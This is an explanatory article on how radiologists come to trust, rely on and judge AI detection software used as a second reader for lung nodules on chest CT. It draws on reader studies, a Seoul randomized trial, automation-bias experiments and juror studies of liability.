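# How radiologists come to trust and rely on AI as a second reader for lung nodules

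## Lung nodules, missed findings and the software used as a second reader

A lung nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung that shows up on a scan. Most nodules are harmless, such as tiny lymph nodes or calcified scars, but a few are early lung cancers. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look for nodules on computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest. Detection software, now usually a neural network, can search the same scan and mark places where a nodule may be. Older texts call it computer-aided detection (CAD). When the software serves as a second reader, the radiologist reads the whole scan alone before looking at the marks. Trust affects how the radiologist responds to those marks, so the benefit to the patient depends on it as well as on the software's accuracy.

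### How a radiologist reads a chest CT

Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026), in *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, define a nodule as a spot between 3 mm and 3 cm across, and give a prevalence of 13% in routine imaging and 33% in screening. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* (2026) reports nodules in about a third of all chest CT scans, with over 95% of the nodules benign. These figures depend heavily on the smallest size recorded. Rubin (2015), in *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, notes that nodules of 2 mm or less appear in virtually every adult's scan, and sees essentially no point in reporting them in screening. The radiologist's job is therefore to find the nodules that are large or unusual enough to need follow-up, rather than every spot.

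A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, which *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares to the slices of a loaf of bread. As the radiologist scrolls through the stack, a nodule appears suddenly, stays for a few slices and disappears. A blood vessel cut crosswise also looks like a round dot on any single slice, but scrolling lets the radiologist tell it from a nodule because its dot continues from one slice to the next.

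According to Rubin, a scan has about 300 slices of more than 260,000 pixels each, and a 5-mm nodule covers about 1/2,000 of the image on the slices where it appears. Even under ideal circumstances, the radiologist has two to five minutes to search the scan.

### Why nodules go unseen

Size has the most effect on whether radiologists find a nodule. Rubin reports that they find medium and large nodules consistently, but both sensitivity (the share of real nodules that a reader finds) and agreement between readers drop substantially below 8 to 10 mm. Position also matters. Rubin shows two 12-mm nodules side by side. The one in open lung is easy to spot, while the one among blood vessels of 5 to 8 mm nearly disappears, although it is bigger than any of them. On a plain chest X-ray, which flattens the chest into one picture, a rib can also cover a nodule. CT removes that overlap, but there are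 still places where nodules are hard to see. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (2023) lists the top of the lung and the area around the hilum, where vessels and airways enter, among the blind spots of the chest.

Some nodules, called ground-glass nodules, are also faint and look like hazy patches rather than solid dots. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 102 routine scans. One radiologist's odds of finding a ground-glass nodule were about a fifth of the odds for a solid one, and the odds for a nodule beside a vessel were less than a third of the odds for one elsewhere. The other radiologist, who had 14 fewer years of experience, found more nodules overall and showed no statistically significant weakness with any kind of nodule.

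*Errors in Radiology* (2024) lists several causes of error that involve the reader, including fatigue, hurried reading, interruptions and "satisfaction of search", in which a reader who has found one abnormality overlooks another. Interruptions did not increase misses in the nodule experiment in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (2017), where readers missed 1.82 nodules per lung when interrupted and 1.89 when not.

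Radiologists can miss a nodule through an error of search, recognition or decision. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at it but doesn't recognize it as a possible nodule. In a decision error, the radiologist notices it but judges it harmless. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine distinguished these errors in the 1970s by tracking radiologists' eyes as they read chest X-rays. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they counted a look of under 600 milliseconds at a missed nodule as a recognition error and a longer look as a decision error. About 30% of errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The 600-millisecond threshold is a proxy that assumes a long look means the radiologist noticed something.

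Search failures account for a larger share of missed nodules on CT than on X-rays, as might be expected when a radiologist has 300 images to read instead of one. In a 2014 experiment that Rubin describes, 13 radiologists looked for artificial 5-mm nodules inserted into real CT scans. On average, their gaze passed close to only 27% of the lung volume and never came close to a quarter of the nodules. They reported 65% of the nodules that their gaze did pass close to. Out of 100 nodules, then, they reported about 49, looked near another 26 without reporting them, and never looked near the other 25. Search failures therefore made up about half of the misses, compared with 30% on X-rays.

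Radiologists' eyes can respond to a nodule even when they don't report it. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists as they read 18 scans containing 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average, but their gaze rested on the missed ones for 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 for normal tissue, and their pupils were wider. Six people without medical training showed neither effect. The experiment was very small, but if the findings hold up, some of the software's marks will send radiologists back to places where their gaze had already lingered.

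### How often it happens

Published miss rates range from under 10% to well over half, and much of the variation comes from which nodules the researchers counted. Radiologists in the 2014 experiment missed 51% of the nodules, all of which were artificial and 5 mm across. Readers in the 2017 interruption experiment missed 30%. The two radiologists in Watanabe's 2026 comparison missed only 6% and 10%, but nearly half of those nodules were larger than 8 mm, and the radiologists were told to mark everything above a minimum size. Measured miss rates also depend on who decides what counts as a nodule. Rubin cites a 2009 experiment in which radiologists' measured sensitivity ranged from 51% to 83% depending on which experienced colleagues made that decision.

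Missed cancers are much rarer than missed nodules. Rubin reports that radiologists' sensitivity for cancer was 94% to 96% in the repeat rounds of two large screening trials, the American NLST and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON. Cancers tend to grow, and a yearly scan gives the radiologist another chance to find them.

In 2014, investigators in I-ELCAP, an international screening programme, re-examined the previous year's scans of 104 people with newly diagnosed lung cancer. The cancer was not visible in 23% of cases. In 54% it was visible but the radiologist had missed it, and in the remaining 23% the radiologist had seen it but not classed it as malignant. Of the 56 visible cancers that radiologists missed, 38% were about the same size as the blood vessels around them.

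In 2014, NELSON's investigators reviewed 34 cancers that were found after a baseline screen had failed to catch them. They attributed 17 to radiologists' errors, 13 of which were errors of detection. Five of those 13 cancers were inside an airway. Four others showed no visible lesion in the lung, only signs of spread such as swollen lymph nodes. A program that marks nodules would have had nothing to mark in those four, even if it detected every nodule.

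### One scan, three arrangements

Suppose a former smoker's screening scan shows an obvious 9-mm nodule in the left upper lobe and a 6-mm nodule against a blood vessel in the right lower lobe. The software marks both. It also makes a false mark, meaning a mark on something that is not a nodule, at a fork in a blood vessel. Lancaster, Heuvelmans and Oudkerk (2022) distinguish three ways of combining the radiologist's reading with the software's in *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening*.

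When the software is used as a second reader, its marks are hidden at first. The radiologist scrolls through all 300 slices, records the 9-mm nodule and misses the 6-mm one. After finishing, she switches on the marks and sees three. The first is on the nodule she has already recorded. She scrolls through the second, sees that it is a dividing blood vessel and dismisses it. The third is on the 6-mm nodule, which she adds to her report. This order keeps her first reading independent of the software, so she can still find nodules it fails to mark, and the marks can then show her nodules she overlooked. This works only if she does the first reading properly and does not delete a finding of her own because it has no mark.

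When the software is used as a concurrent reader, its three marks are visible from the first slice. The radiologist still has to read the whole scan, but the 6-mm nodule already has a box around it when she reaches it. This order mainly saves her time, but it leaves no record of what she would have found unaided, and it is unclear whether she searches the unmarked lung as hard as before.

When the software is the first reader, it searches the scan and the radiologist looks only at the places it flags, three in this case. This saves the most work but, as Lancaster and colleagues point out, requires the most accuracy, because the radiologist never sees a nodule that the software misses. If the software had missed the 6-mm nodule, nobody would have found it until the next scan.

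Reading a scan independently before consulting the software takes longer. In one comparison that Rubin cites, readings took 210 seconds with the software as second reader and 132 seconds with it as concurrent reader, with no significant difference in diagnostic performance. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies from 2017 to 2022. Compared with unaided reading, concurrent reading shortened reporting time by 11% to 30%, while second reading lengthened it by 11% to 26%. In the two studies that compared the arrangements directly, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher with second reading. The reviewers concluded that concurrent reading is much more feasible in a busy department. They also judged all 17 studies to be at high risk of bias in some part of their design, so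 the two-point difference is weak evidence for choosing either arrangement.

### From early CAD to neural networks

Early detection programs picked out suspicious regions by measuring features of the image. Rubin describes a 2002 test on lung cancers that radiologists had missed. The program found 84% of them but also made 28 false marks per scan. The slices were 10 mm thick, so a chest scan had perhaps 30 of them, and the radiologist would have seen nearly one false mark per slice. Later programs did better. Lancaster and colleagues describe a test of four systems that found up to 70% of the cancers radiologists had missed, though they also missed 20% of the cancers radiologists had found. Still, Rubin wrote in 2015 that radiologists rarely used lung CAD in practice, even after more than a decade of refinement.

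Neural networks replaced the hand-made features with patterns learned from example scans. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) used a network that works in a typical way in a simulated reading room. It takes in a CT scan and lists locations, each with a radius, and another network adds a probability of cancer. As with the older programs, the maker has to set a threshold for what counts as a nodule. A lower threshold catches more real nodules but also produces more false marks.

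False marks fell sharply in some products, though not in all. The program Veye Chest had 88% sensitivity with about one false mark per scan on scans from 2018 to 2020 in a Dutch hospital, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team reports success with CAD software for lung nodules*. A product tested in *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* (2024) reached 96% sensitivity on Japanese screening scans but averaged seven false marks per scan and missed three of 43 cancers.

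More recent figures come from several kinds of test. Watanabe and colleagues ran two commercial systems on routine scans with thick, 5-mm slices. Jöbstl and colleagues ran three on 740 routine scans with thin slices and counted only marks of 5 mm and up. They had no human reading for comparison, so they could count wrong marks but not measure sensitivity. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (2026) tested two widely used systems on low-dose scans against a consensus of radiologists. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* (2026), a copy of a summary that Fujifilm filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports a test of the product on 300 screening scans, 200 of them normal.

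| Software | Sensitivity | False marks per scan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Synapse Lung Nodule AI | 78.3% | 0.76 | Innolitics |
| Fujifilm FS-AI688 | 89.2% | 5.28 | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Plus.Lung.Nodule | 80.2% | 7.97 | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Two systems, vendors A and B | 87% and 86% | not given | *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* |
| Siemens AI-Rad Companion | not measured | 0.41 | Jöbstl and colleagues |
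| contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT | not measured | 0.49 | Jöbstl and colleagues |
| MeVis Veolity LungCAD | not measured | 0.99 | Jöbstl and colleagues |

These products miss between a tenth and a fifth of nodules. The number of false marks varies almost twentyfold, but differences in slice thickness, minimum nodule size and patient selection probably explain much of that, so the table is not a ranking of the products.

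The two radiologists in Watanabe's comparison had higher sensitivity than both systems and made fewer false calls. That result deserves some caution, because the experts who set the reference standard had seen the radiologists' findings and the software's marks. Jöbstl's count of disagreements between tools is harder to dismiss. The three tools found similar numbers of nodules that needed follow-up, but 102 such nodules were marked by at least one tool and missed by at least one other. The nodules missed by the software will therefore differ between hospitals that use different tools. Depending on the tool, 41% to 57% of the missed nodules had a calculated cancer risk of 10% or more.

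### What US clearances say about the order of reading

The FDA clears much of this software through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the clearance of Synapse Lung Nodule AI on 27 May 2026 for use as a concurrent reader. Fujifilm's summary compares it with an earlier product, ClearRead CT, and lists the reading order of both as concurrent. V5med Lung AI, cleared in March 2025, can also run in concurrent mode, according to Innolitics (2025).

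Other clearances have different terms. The text for AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD, which Innolitics also reproduces, allows use as a second reader once the radiologist has completed an initial read. Siemens's syngo.CT Lung CAD may serve either as a second reader or as what its clearance text calls a "concurrent first reader", and Innolitics' *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)* shows that a later version offers the same choice. Despite that confusing phrase, the radiologist must still review the full case afterwards and may not look only at the marks. For plain chest X-rays, an FDA document specifies qXR-LN as a second reader.

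Second reading is one of the approved reading orders, but some new products are approved for a different order. Approval does not show whether radiologists still follow the order on the label after years of use.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for detection software means accepting, checking, dismissing or ignoring a mark. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Ewals and colleagues built their 2024 simulation around this distinction, measuring radiologists' trust directly and separately recording whether the radiologists changed their assessments after seeing the software's output.

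Trust and reliance can easily occur separately. For example, a radiologist who thinks highly of her software sees that it has marked a 6-mm dot beside a vessel. She scrolls through the slices, finds that the dot is a branch of the vessel and dismisses the mark. She trusts the software but rightly did not rely on it here. A colleague thinks the same software is poor. Late in a long shift, he notices a faint spot near the hilum and means to come back to it. When the software's marks appear, none is on the spot, so he signs the report without looking again. He has relied on the software, even though he would say he does not trust it.

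Whether he was wrong to do so depends on how good the software is at detecting that kind of nodule. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Reliance is calibrated when it follows the software's accuracy for the kind of case at hand. For one of Watanabe's two systems, the odds of detecting a nodule in the central part of the lung were about a third of the odds elsewhere, a difference that an overall sensitivity of 89% does not show. With that system, a missing mark near the hilum should reassure a radiologist much less than a missing mark at the edge of the lung.

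Radiologists can rely on the software too much or too little. A radiologist who misses a real nodule that the software also failed to mark has made an omission error. Reporting a vessel as a nodule because the software marked it is a commission error. Many such errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance means dismissing or ignoring output that is correct.

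An omission error does not prove automation bias. In the 2014 experiment, radiologists working without software missed about half of the 5-mm nodules. To show that software made a radiologist miss more nodules, a researcher has to know what the same radiologist would have found without it.

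## What the second reading adds and how radiologists judge its marks

A second reading adds a nodule to the report only if the radiologist missed it, the software marks it and she accepts the mark. Let R be the radiologist's sensitivity on her first reading, M the share of her missed nodules that the software marks, and A the share of those marks that she accepts. She finds R of the nodules unaided and misses 1 − R. Multiplying the missed share by M and then by A gives the share that the second reading recovers:

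final sensitivity = R + (1 − R) × M × A

Suppose a set of scans contains 100 nodules, and R is 0.80, M is 0.60 and A is 0.75. The radiologist finds 80 nodules and misses 20. The software marks 12 of those 20, and she accepts nine of the 12 marks, which brings her total to 89. Of the 11 nodules still missing from her report, the software left eight unmarked, and she dismissed its correct marks on the other three.

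Halving A, the share of correct marks the radiologist accepts, would halve the number of nodules the second reading adds. Halving M, the share of her missed nodules that the program finds, would have the same effect. A radiologist who misses few nodules has little to gain from the second reading. With R at 0.95 and the same M and A, it adds about two nodules per hundred instead of nine.

The formula assumes that the radiologist keeps everything she found the first time. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when readers may also withdraw findings. Six readers, five of them residents, read 140 chest X-rays, first without and then with the marks of an older program. In the first half of the experiment, their sensitivity was 65% without the marks. With them, it was 69% when the researchers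 counted only the findings readers added, and 66% when they also counted those readers withdrew. None of these differences was statistically significant.

*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger loss in a CT study by Beyer and colleagues, where sensitivity fell from 56.5% to 52.9% with the software as second reader. The formula can't produce a fall, so those readers must have withdrawn correct findings or searched less carefully the first time.

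### Why the software does worse on the nodules a radiologist misses

Makers advertise a program's sensitivity for all the nodules in a test set, most of which a radiologist would have found anyway. M covers only the nodules she missed, which tend to be hard for the software too. De Boo and colleagues graded nodules by how clearly they stood out on the X-ray. The program found 100% of the most conspicuous nodules, 54% of the moderately conspicuous ones, 44% of the less conspicuous ones and 22% of the least conspicuous.

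Software with an advertised sensitivity of 85% can therefore have an M of 0.60. In the example, the software marks 12 of the 20 nodules that the radiologist missed. To reach 85 out of 100, it also has to mark 73 of the 80 that she found, or 91%, so it performs much better on the nodules she finds without help.

Direct measurements of M, the share of missed cancers that the software marks, vary widely. De Boo and colleagues cite two older X-ray studies in which software marked 35% and 47% of the lung tumours that radiologists had missed. On CT, the early program that Rubin describes found 84% of missed cancers, and the best of the four systems that Lancaster and colleagues describe found 70%.

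Whether the software finds a nodule the radiologist missed probably depends largely on why she missed it. If she never looked near it, the nodule may be easy to see, and the software should find it about as often as any other. If she looked at it and took it for a vessel, the software may well make the same mistake. Misses of the first kind, called search failures, made up about half of the misses in the 2014 eye-tracking experiment on CT, so M could be closer to the advertised figure on CT than on X-rays.

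### What reader studies measured

In a reader study, the same radiologists read a fixed set of scans with and without software, and researchers compare the results with a reference standard. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a reader study of chest X-rays in which the software was used strictly as a second reader. Nine radiologists and six other physicians read 300 X-rays from 40 US hospitals. With the software, their sensitivity, counted per X-ray, rose from 72.8% to 83.5%. They recovered 10.7 of the 27.2 percentage points they had missed at first, so M × A was about 0.39, slightly below the 0.45 in the example. Their specificity, the share of nodule-free X-rays they correctly called clear, stayed at about 72%.

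The largest recent reader study on CT is Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues' *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). Sixteen American radiologists each read 340 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least a month apart. The researchers deliberately made the set hard. It had 133 scans with lung cancer, 61 with benign nodules of 4 mm or more and 146 normal scans, and many of the small cancers came from early rounds of the NLST. With the software, mean sensitivity rose from 58.5% to 72.7% and specificity barely changed. Some of the marks helped readers find cancers that radiologists had missed in the original trial.

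HealthManagement's *AI support enhances lung nodule detection* explains that the software's output was available from the start of each reading, so the study did not test second reading. This also helps explain why the mean time per scan fell from 133 to 116 seconds. The results still offer some evidence about whether radiologists accept the software's marks. The software alone found 80.4% of the nodules, with 1.37 false marks per scan. Radiologists who accepted every correct mark would have found at least 80.4%, but the radiologists in this study found 72.7%. If Schroeder and colleagues scored both in the same way, the radiologists left at least eight correctly marked nodules in every hundred out of their reports.

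Older reviews found gains that varied widely. Li and colleagues reviewed 20 second-reader studies of chest imaging published up to 2021, 16 of them on nodules. Some found a significant improvement only among junior readers, as one would expect if juniors miss more. But at least one X-ray study found an improvement among board-certified radiologists and none among residents. In a 2023 review of CT studies, Ewals and colleagues found sensitivity gains ranging from 6.7 to 55.6 percentage points. They attribute one of the largest, from 34.2% to 88.4%, to a poor reference standard. The researchers in that study treated every finding by the software or the radiologists as a real nodule, so a false mark could count as one.

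Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled seven CT studies of both old programs and neural networks. In the five with a second-reader design, sensitivity ranged from 20.9% to 73.5% unaided and from 38% to 85.7% aided. Across all seven studies, aided readers found 1.39 times as many nodules as unaided readers (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). Singh and colleagues warn that this interval is probably too narrow, because the original studies did not report the correlation between paired readings.

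The ratio doesn't apply to a good radiologist either. If she already finds 80% of nodules, 1.39 times as many would be 111% of them. The formula avoids this because it applies the software's help only to the nodules she misses.

### The Seoul trial

Readers in an experiment know they are being tested, and their reports don't affect patients. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (2026), tested software in ordinary practice instead. Between May and September 2025, they randomly assigned 911 adults without symptoms to have their scans read with or without the software. The participants had all chosen to have a low-dose chest CT as part of a health check at Seoul National University Hospital.

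Ten chest radiologists read the scans and reported only nodules of 4 mm or more. Yee reports in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* that they had one to 25 years of experience after specialist training, and that the software was Aview Lung Nodule CAD. It detected, classified and measured nodules and displayed the results in the radiologists' usual image viewer. The trial compared reading with and without the software but did not compare reading orders.

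| Outcome | Without software (464 people) | With software (447 people) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% | 0.002 |
| Nodule in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% | 0.03 |
| Follow-up CT recommended | 7.4% | 15.3% | 0.04 |
| Mean reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | 0.23 |
| Lung cancer diagnosed within about seven months | 0 | 0 | |

Radiologists use the Lung-RADS scale to sort screening results by risk. Category 3 means probably benign and category 4 means suspicious, and both call for more than the usual yearly scan. With the software, radiologists put 66 more people per 1,000 into these two categories and recommended follow-up scans for 79 more per 1,000.

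The software did not significantly change reading time, the main outcome. According to Yee, the investigators suggested that this was because the software was imperfectly integrated with the hospital's systems and because radiologists may examine its output more closely when a real patient's care depends on it.

A detection in this trial means that a radiologist reported a nodule, so the rise in detections may include false marks that radiologists accepted. The software also measured the nodules, and some people may have moved into a higher category because it gave a larger diameter for a nodule that the radiologist would have reported anyway. In an earlier review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) noted that assisted readers tended to put nodules into higher risk categories.

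### Whether finding more nodules helps patients

Most of the extra nodules are harmless, and finding one helps a patient only if it is a cancer caught early enough for treatment to work better. There is good reason to think early detection can help. Ewals and colleagues cite the NLST, in which CT screening reduced lung cancer deaths by 20%, even though 96.4% of the positive results were benign. But that reduction came from screening as a whole, so it doesn't show how many more deaths software would prevent.

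The absence of cancers in the Seoul trial is inconclusive. The trial had fewer than a thousand participants, who were people having a health check rather than heavy smokers, and seven months is a short time in which to tell whether a small nodule is cancerous. So far, though, the software group has had twice the rate of follow-up recommendations without any cancers being found.

An earlier trial on chest X-rays gave more encouraging results. AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* reports that radiologists using AI software found malignant nodules in eight of 5,238 people at a health check, while those without it found none in a group of the same size. If randomization made the groups alike, the second group probably contained several cancers that nobody reported. The trial measured detection but not survival.

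Geppert and colleagues weighed such gains against the added false positives in CT screening, using 11 studies with 19,770 participants. Aided readers' sensitivity for cancer was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than unaided readers', and their specificity was 6 to 8 points lower. If one person in 200 has lung cancer, aided readers screening a million people would find 150 to 750 more of the 5,000 cancers. They would also place 59,700 to 79,600 of the 995,000 people without cancer under unnecessary CT surveillance, or about 80 to 530 people for each extra cancer found. All 11 studies were at high risk of bias, and most used the software as a concurrent reader, so the range is at best a rough guide to second reading.

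Meesun Lee and colleagues, also in Seoul, compared three roles for one program using the scans of 366 people. The software could select the scans that a radiologist needed to read, assist during the reading, or serve as a backup, which is the role closest to a second reader. According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, only selecting scans had a higher net benefit than reading without software. Net benefit is a score for correct findings minus a penalty for false alarms. Hall (2025), in *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?*, reports that selecting scans also cut reading time by 12% and slightly reduced the share of people recalled. A backup that mostly adds findings can easily score badly because it also adds false alarms.

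A pilot at six European hospitals combined detection software with a clinic that tracked each patient's follow-up. McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, reports early lung cancer in 1.6% of the flagged patients. The clinic matters because reporting a nodule doesn't help the patient if nobody follows it up. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of those cancers radiologists would have found without the software.

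### Judging an unexpected mark

When the AI marks something the radiologist has not reported, she first scrolls through the slices to rule out a vessel, and may view the spot from another angle. If the patient has an earlier scan, she looks for the spot there too. One that has stayed the same size for years is usually harmless, but a new one needs attention.

Once a radiologist decides that an AI mark shows a nodule, she still has to decide whether to report it. The radiologists in the Seoul trial left out calcified nodules and any under 4 mm, so it was not a mistake to leave out a 3-mm nodule that the AI had marked correctly. Researchers who count every dismissed correct mark as under-reliance will therefore overstate how common it is.

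A radiologist's judgment of a mark also depends on how she missed the nodule. Accepting the mark means reversing her own decision if she saw the spot and dismissed it, but not if she never looked there. Li and colleagues, drawing on work by Gaube and colleagues, suggest that when software fails to improve radiologists' performance, the reason is more their confidence in their own ability than distrust of the software.

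Her experience with earlier marks gives her another reason for doubt. Suppose the software makes two false marks per scan and finds one real nodule that she missed in every 20 scans. Over 20 scans, she sees 40 false marks and one correct one, so only 1 mark in 41 is correct. This count excludes marks on nodules she has already reported, since they add nothing to her report. These numbers fit the earlier example if the 100 nodules came from 240 scans, which would produce 480 false marks along with the 12 correct marks on missed nodules.

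The share of new marks that are correct varies greatly by product. The programs in the previous section's table made between 0.41 and 7.97 false marks per scan. If each program found one new nodule per 20 scans, the correct share would range from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 160.

Before she looks at a new mark, the odds are 40 to 1 against its being a real nodule. To make the odds even, she has to see something that is 40 times as common among real nodules as among false marks. A round spot that touches no vessel and disappears after a few slices might well meet that standard. A slight thickening where two vessels meet will not, although a few of those thickenings are nodules. A careful radiologist who wants to avoid false alarms will therefore dismiss some correct marks, and these will tend to be on faint nodules next to vessels, which she was likely to miss on her own.

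A high dismissal rate is weak evidence of how well a radiologist judges the software's marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a mammography study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. When only 1 in 41 new marks is correct, a radiologist who never made a mistake would reject 97.6% of them.

### Correct marks that radiologists dismiss

To measure A, a researcher has to count the marks on real nodules separately. In De Boo's experiment, the program correctly marked 32 nodules, which gave the six readers 192 chances to accept a correct mark. They dismissed the mark in 32 of those cases, or 17%. This suggests an A of 0.83, but many of the 192 marks were on nodules that the readers had already found, and those are easy to accept. Of the dismissed marks, 78% were on nodules of low or very low conspicuity.

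De Boo and colleagues also cite an earlier X-ray study by de Hoop and colleagues that counted only marks on cancers the reader had missed. Readers dismissed 46 of these 59 marks, so A was 0.22. With that value in the example, the radiologist would finish with about 83 nodules instead of 89 and lose most of the benefit of the second reading. De Boo's team suspected that readers dismissed correct marks because they lacked experience with the software, so the team discussed every case with them after each batch of 35 X-rays. Readers still dismissed 16 correct marks in each half of the experiment.

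Both studies used X-rays and programs from before neural networks. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of current CT software with radiologists' reports for 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The 18 chest radiologists who wrote the reports could see the output, but their reports differed from it in 84% of cases on the presence, number, size or location of nodules. A senior chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two.

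That supports overruling the software, but less strongly than it first appears, because the reviewer could see both the report and the software's output, and an experienced radiologist may be inclined to agree with colleagues in the same department. The classification of the disagreements also seems loose. The researchers classified 52.3% of all scans as having a disagreement over a nodule that could affect care, generally one of 6 mm or more, yet one of their printed examples is a 2-mm nodule. Still, their results show that these radiologists were far from accepting whatever the software displayed.

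Mammography offers a more detailed comparison. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) gave eight radiologists 300 mammographic examinations, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had missed in practice. The readers ignored 71% of the software's correct marks on cancers they had missed without it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* gives their sensitivity as 58% without the software and 64% with it. They therefore recovered 6 of the 42 percentage points they had missed. Since they did so by accepting 29% of the correct marks, the software must have marked roughly half of the missed cancers, which is an estimate of M. Had they accepted 75%, their sensitivity would have reached about 73%.

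The same readers correctly ignored most of the false marks, of which there were about 600, or roughly two per case. Mammography takes two views of each breast, and *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an earlier Diagnostic Imaging report on the experiment, reports that readers were twice as likely to reject a mark when the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. They may have taken the missing second mark as evidence against the first. A radiologist reading a chest CT has no such pair of marks to compare.

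Radiologists also seem to give less weight to a mark from software than to one from a colleague. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a mammography trial with nearly 55,000 women in which readers were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than the software's. This could be prejudice against machines, or it could be a sensible response if the colleague raises far fewer false alarms, since each human mark would then deserve more attention.

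### False marks that radiologists accept

De Boo's readers made few commission errors. Six readers each judged the program's 260 false marks, and they accepted a false mark in 16 of these 1,560 judgments, or about 1%. If the radiologist in the example accepted false marks at the same rate, she would add about five false nodules to her report along with the nine real ones.

Evidence from CT is less reassuring. In the review by Singh and colleagues, four of the five studies that reported false findings per scan found more of them with software. Ewals and colleagues found an increase in five of six studies, though they considered it minor. The reader studies by Schroeder and by Robert found almost no loss of specificity. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the programs made different numbers of false marks and the researchers defined false findings differently.

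None of those comparisons isolates what happens when the software is wrong. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that did address this. Radiologists made more false positive calls when the software gave incorrect results.

An experiment outside lung imaging shows how much experience can matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which software had marked harmless variations in the arteries as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. The task is fairly similar to finding lung nodules, because in both a normal branching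 vessel can be mistaken for something dangerous. But there were only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually cautious or credulous person could have changed the result.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers followed wrong suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that they assigned the correct category to 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct to establish the AI's credibility. Each suggestion was a complete assessment of the mammogram, which left readers less to work out than a circle around a spot would. The experiment shows how far radiologists can be misled by a source they have reason to believe,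 but a nodule program that is wrong about 40 of every 41 new marks would hardly build the same credibility.

### Jurors and patients

The software's output can stay on file after the radiologist dismisses a mark. If the spot later turns out to be cancer, the patient can find out that the software flagged it. *Translating potential improvement in the precision and accuracy of lung nodule measurements* concludes that, in that case, the patient may justifiably ask why the radiologist overrode the software.

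Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere have tested how jurors might respond. In the first experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued over a missed finding. One case involved a brain bleed, and the other involved a chest abnormality for which delayed treatment led to the patient's death (Medicine@Brown, 2025). Michael Bernstein, the lead author, concluded that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

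Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that even when the AI also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the plaintiff against the radiologist. That share dropped to a third when the researchers told participants how often the AI was wrong in calling a scan clear. For a dismissed nodule mark, the equivalent information would be how often a new mark is false. Jurors told that the computer found the cancer may think the radiologist was careless unless they also learn about the other 40 marks.

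Reading order matters to jurors as well. In a second experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it before and after, as she would with AI as a second reader. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk.

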